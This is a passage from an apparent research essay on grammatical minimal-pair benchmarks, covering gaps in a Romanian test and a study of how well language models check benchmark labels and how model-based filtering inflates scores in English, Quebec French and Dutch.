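| Questions out of adverbial clauses | 99.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 | 23.7 |

The last row concerns an island effect, like the one that rules out the English "What did she leave because he said?"

The treebank pairs leave out "pe" and clitic doubling, but this hides little about strong models, since the Romanian models handle both well. The pairs also leave out the constructions on which the models do worst, which are clitics in negative commands and questions that extract a phrase from an adverbial clause. Judged only by their treebank scores of 95% and 98%, both models would seem to have nearly mastered Romanian grammar.

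People scored low on object marking by animacy, which is a reason to be careful with these results. In one pair from that row, most participants chose the sentence that the authors had labelled as worse. The authors' notes describe that sentence as degraded rather than ungrammatical.

MultiBLiMP has these gaps because it uses one procedure for every language, not because it uses treebanks. A program with rules like those in RuBLiMP could delete "pe" or "nu" from real Romanian sentences. A linguist would have to write the rules, and someone would have to check the results, because some objects don't need "pe".

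### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test how much the source of the pairs matters by having linguists, a language model and a rule-based program each make pairs for the same few phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, "pe" and double negatives. The same speakers would judge every pair, and the researchers would report scores by both raw probability and SLOR, before and after removing disputed pairs.

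They could separate the effects of vocabulary and structure by making a second version of each set with nouns, verbs and adjectives of matched frequency, much as White and Arase replaced the words in BLiMP. If the gap between the sources disappeared in the second version, vocabulary would be the main cause. If the gap appeared only after disputed pairs were removed, the filter would be the cause. If it remained after both changes, that would suggest the cause is the kinds of sentence each source tends to produce.

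Such an experiment would need about 430 pairs from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy at the usual level of significance. To detect that difference within each phenomenon, linguists would have to write about 430 pairs per phenomenon instead of the ten they wrote for BLiMP-RO.

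## Language models as checkers of test labels

Some test builders have a language model write minimal pairs and then have people check them. Replacing the people with a model could save more labour. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Guofang Tang and Zheng Qu tested how well current models check the pairs and how their decisions change the scores of the models under test.

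### Why shared preferences are a problem

A checker may make the same mistake as the model under test if both learned from similar text. For example, the intended sentence in a pair may contain a word that speakers accept but that rarely appears in that text. Both the model and the checker may then prefer the other sentence, so the model gets the pair wrong and the checker flags the label as a mistake. If the builder then deletes the pair, the test loses an item on which models and speakers differ, and the model's score goes up.

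Work on other tasks gives some reason to expect this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

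### Human judges and model checkers

Tang and Qu needed datasets that include every judge's individual choice. They used 348 BLiMP pairs with about 20 judges each, and *QFrBLiMP*, a Quebec French test by Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) with 12 judges per pair. They dropped 18 French pairs whose two sentences were identical, which left 1,693 French pairs.

A label's human support is the share of judges who choose the intended sentence, and a label is unsupported if that share is half or less. A six-six split among the French judges therefore counts as unsupported. In total, 19 of the English labels (5.5%) and 112 of the French labels (6.6%) were unsupported.

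Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each checked the sentence pairs in two ways, which made six checkers. In forced choice, the model saw both sentences and picked one, and Tang and Qu flagged the pair if it picked the unintended sentence. In rating, the model scored each sentence from 1 to 5, with the two sentences of a pair in separate batches, and they flagged the pair unless the intended sentence scored higher. The seventh checker was the majority vote of the three forced-choice checkers.

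For comparison, Tang and Qu drew one, three or five of each pair's human judges at random and let the remaining judges decide whether the label had support, so that no judge's vote counted towards the answer it was compared with. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. They fixed their measures and criteria before any checker judged a pair, and those for the effect on scores before scoring any model, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

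### High agreement with poor detection

The table shows the results on BLiMP. The last column is the share of each checker's flagged labels that were actually unsupported.

| Checker | Agreement with the human majority (%) | Unsupported labels caught (%) | Correct flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human judge | 86.9 | 47 | 16 |
| Three human judges | 91.9 | 46 | 26 |
| Five human judges | 93.4 | 44 | 32 |
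| Gemini, forced choice | 95.3 | 9 | 36 |
| Claude, forced choice | 94.0 | 20 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna, forced choice | 93.7 | 17 | 21 |
| Majority of the three models | 94.9 | 11 | 29 |
| Gemini, rating | 90.1 | 39 | 19 |
| Claude, rating | 82.7 | 52 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 81.2 | 38 | 9 |

The forced-choice checkers agreed with the majority more often than five people did, yet caught far fewer unsupported labels than one person. This can happen when few labels are unsupported. In a test of 100 pairs with five unsupported labels, for example, a checker that approves everything would agree with the majority on 95 pairs and catch none of the five. A checker that catches three of the five but wrongly flags ten good pairs would agree on only 88. The first checker has higher agreement, although the builder would learn nothing from using it.

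The same problem could affect general methods for deciding when a model may replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares how closely a model matches a group of annotators with how closely one of the group's own members does. Its results vary even within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour but struggled with shape. The forced-choice checkers would probably look good by such a standard on BLiMP, because they agree with the majority more often than a single judge does.

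People were not very good at finding unsupported labels either, and adding judges reduced false alarms without catching more of these labels. This is probably because speakers disagree about most of them, and few are plainly wrong. When the other judges had failed to support a label, one more judge still chose the intended sentence slightly more than half the time. In one BLiMP pair, the judges split evenly between the intended sentence, "James is pleasant to flee from", and "James is apt to flee from". They also split evenly between "La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête" and the same sentence with the singular verb "organise", probably because both are in use. None of the seven checkers flagged either pair.

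On a pair like this, a human vote is close to a coin toss, so a single judge catches about half of such pairs by chance, while a model that always agrees with the author's label catches none. Some of the human advantage therefore comes from disagreement among people rather than from any judge knowing which labels are doubtful. But a builder who wants to know where speakers disagree still needs their votes, because a model's single forced choice doesn't show whether speakers are split.

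The forced-choice checkers did better in French, where they caught 38% to 46% of unsupported labels, compared with 50% for one judge, and raised fewer false alarms. On F1, which combines the last two columns of the table, the best model checker beat one human judge in both languages but fell short of three. The rating checkers caught up to 75% of the unsupported French labels, but they also flagged 5% to 23% of pairs that at least three quarters of the judges supported.

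Tang and Qu later showed the checker the intended label and asked whether most speakers would agree with it. This caught 28% to 40% of the unsupported BLiMP labels, with many false alarms. They write that F1 never exceeded that of a single judge, but their table has two small exceptions, 0.244 against 0.239 in English and 0.321 against 0.304 in French.

The formal test of whether models can replace judges was inconclusive. It covered only BLiMP, because the French judgments fell below the reliability that Tang and Qu had required in advance. For a clear result, the best checker's F1 had to be reliably below that of three judges. It was 0.077 lower, but with only 19 unsupported labels, the 95% interval ran from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher. Under the protocol, this outcome counted as a "weak pass". Some of the 19 labels may not be in the published test, because the file of judgments covers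 70 paradigms instead of 67 and may include those that Warstadt and colleagues rejected because people didn't support enough of their labels.

### What filtering does to scores

The second part of the study scored ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from families such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The main filter used Gemini's ratings, which had the highest F1 on BLiMP. Tang and Qu looked only at pairs that people supported, and compared the pairs the filter flagged with the ones it accepted. The models were 18.9 points less accurate on the flagged pairs. DeepSeek-7B, which scored close to chance on the French test, had the smallest gap, at 7.1 points. Every other model had a gap of at least 17 points. With the other six checkers, the average gap was between 18.2 and 32.1 points.

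Removing every pair the main filter flagged raised accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. Human filtering also raises scores, because models do badly on labels that people don't support. The next table gives the ten models' average accuracy, calculated from each model's results.

| Test | No filter (%) | Unsupported labels removed (%) | Pairs flagged by Gemini removed (%) |
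|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 78.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Quebec French | 81.9 | 84.4 | 87.8 |

On BLiMP, the two filters raised scores by the same amount. The combined figures of 18.9 and 5.6 points mostly reflect the French test, which contained 341 of the 364 pairs with supported labels that the model filter flagged. The model filter removed 426 pairs from the French test, a quarter of the total, and 85 of them had unsupported labels. Qwen2.5-7B's error rate on the French test fell from 12.1% to 5.6% after model filtering and to 9.0% after human filtering. Someone who saw only the model-filtered result would think that Qwen2.5-7B had about half as many problems with French as the full test found.

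The filter changed the order of at most two of the 45 pairs of models. It also gave no visible advantage to Google's Gemma-2-9B, although Google also makes Gemini. Gemma's French score rose by 6.0 points, almost exactly the average increase. Kim and colleagues had found that judges inflate the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, but one Gemma model is too few to test for that here.

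### Is it the grammar?

Beauchemin and colleagues took their French sentences from an advice website, run by Quebec's language office, that marks usage as correct or incorrect. Their judges were students who practised on 15 pairs and received feedback before they started. The judges' agreement with the test's labels may therefore partly measure how well they know an official standard.

In one pair, the intended sentence has "copinages" where the alternative has the English loanword "plugs". Eleven of the 12 judges chose "copinages", but six of the seven checkers flagged the pair and only two of the ten models preferred the intended sentence. The checkers and models share a preference here that the judges don't have, but it is about vocabulary, and Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that judgments about anglicisms tend to concern style and word choice more than grammar. No single phenomenon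 accounts for the whole result, though, because the gap stayed between 17.5 and 20.3 points whichever one Tang and Qu left out.

Another possible explanation is that the flagged pairs are difficult for everyone. Tang and Qu checked this after seeing their main results, by treating human judges as filters. Supported pairs that one judge flagged were 13.7 points harder for models, and those that a majority of three flagged were 21.7 points harder. The pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged were 19.5 points harder, no more than those flagged by three people, though Gemini flagged over three times as many pairs, which would normally dilute the effect. The forced-choice checkers provide better evidence of a shared preference. They flagged about as many pairs as three judges did, and those pairs were 27.5 to 30.4 points harder.

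These results don't establish why the preferences overlap, but Tang and Qu suggest rare words as one source. They cite White and Arase, who had three English speakers judge 720 of their pairs and allowed them to answer "cannot decide". In the sets where models did worse on rarer words, undecided answers rose from 15.6% for common words to 32.5% for very rare ones. When White and Arase kept only pairs that at least two people supported, the models' drop in accuracy shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Rare words therefore make the judgments harder for people as well as models, and forcing people to choose hides their uncertainty.

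### The Dutch replication

Tang and Qu then repeated the experiment on 756 pairs from BLiMP-NL, keeping the same checkers, main filter, models and criteria. Dutch speakers had rated single sentences on a seven-point scale, and nobody saw both sentences of a pair. Tang and Qu therefore had to define support slightly differently, as the chance that a random rating of the intended sentence is higher than a random rating of the other one. By this measure, 38 labels were unsupported.

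Models scored 13.4 points lower on supported pairs that the filter flagged (95% interval 5.4 to 21.1). Filtering raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random removal. As in English, average scores were practically the same after model filtering and human filtering. Models scored 8.5 points lower on pairs flagged by a single human rater, and only one of the seven checkers was clearly worse on this measure.

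In all three languages, a model filter tends to remove valid pairs that are difficult for models. French was the only language in which it made the test easier than human filtering would have. Nobody has tried this on leading models. They might share more errors with the filter model, since more accurate models share more of their errors on other tasks, but they would also make fewer errors that filtering could remove from the results.

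### What a test builder can delegate

A model's flags contain information, but deleting the flagged pairs is a poor way to use them. The counts below follow from the numbers of flagged and supported pairs in each test.

| Test | Unsupported among flagged pairs | Unsupported among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 8 of 31 (26%) | 11 of 317 (3.5%) |
| Quebec French | 85 of 426 (20%) | 27 of 1,267 (2.1%) |
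| Dutch | 19 of 69 (28%) | 19 of 687 (2.8%) |

A flagged label was seven to ten times as likely to be unsupported as an unflagged one, so a builder can use a model to choose which pairs people should check first. With three judges per pair, checking only the flagged pairs in the French test would take 1,278 judgments, compared with 5,079 for the whole test. Most of the flagged pairs would pass the check and stay in the test, whereas automatic filtering would remove them.

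*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for datasets of sentences translated into formal logic. Language models flag the items most likely to contain errors, and human reviewers check them. About 42% of the items examined had errors, and models scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected answers. A rise in scores after checking is not suspicious when it comes from better labels.

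The model missed more than half of the unsupported labels in English and half in Dutch, so the builder also has to look for them among the pairs it did not flag. People could judge a random sample of these pairs. At the rates in the table, a sample of 300 would contain about six to ten unsupported labels. If people found many more, the remaining unflagged pairs would need checking too.

Adding more models is not a good substitute for this sample. On BLiMP, the majority of three models caught 11% of unsupported labels, fewer than Claude alone. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far such votes repeat one another on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much statistical information as this number of independent judges:

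$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For three leading models from different companies, ρ was 0.56, so n_eff was 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the flags in Tang and Qu's experiments still coincided with small models' errors. A builder therefore can't assume that a strong checker is safe for testing small models, because independence on one task may not hold on another.

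People should also decide what to do with an unsupported label. It may be a mistake, or it may be correct in one dialect but not another, in which case deleting it would hide that variation. Tang and Qu recommend publishing every judge's choice, which would let other researchers set their own threshold. The stable rankings suggest that the choice of filter may matter little for a test meant only to rank models. It matters much more if the builder wants to report how closely models match speakers.
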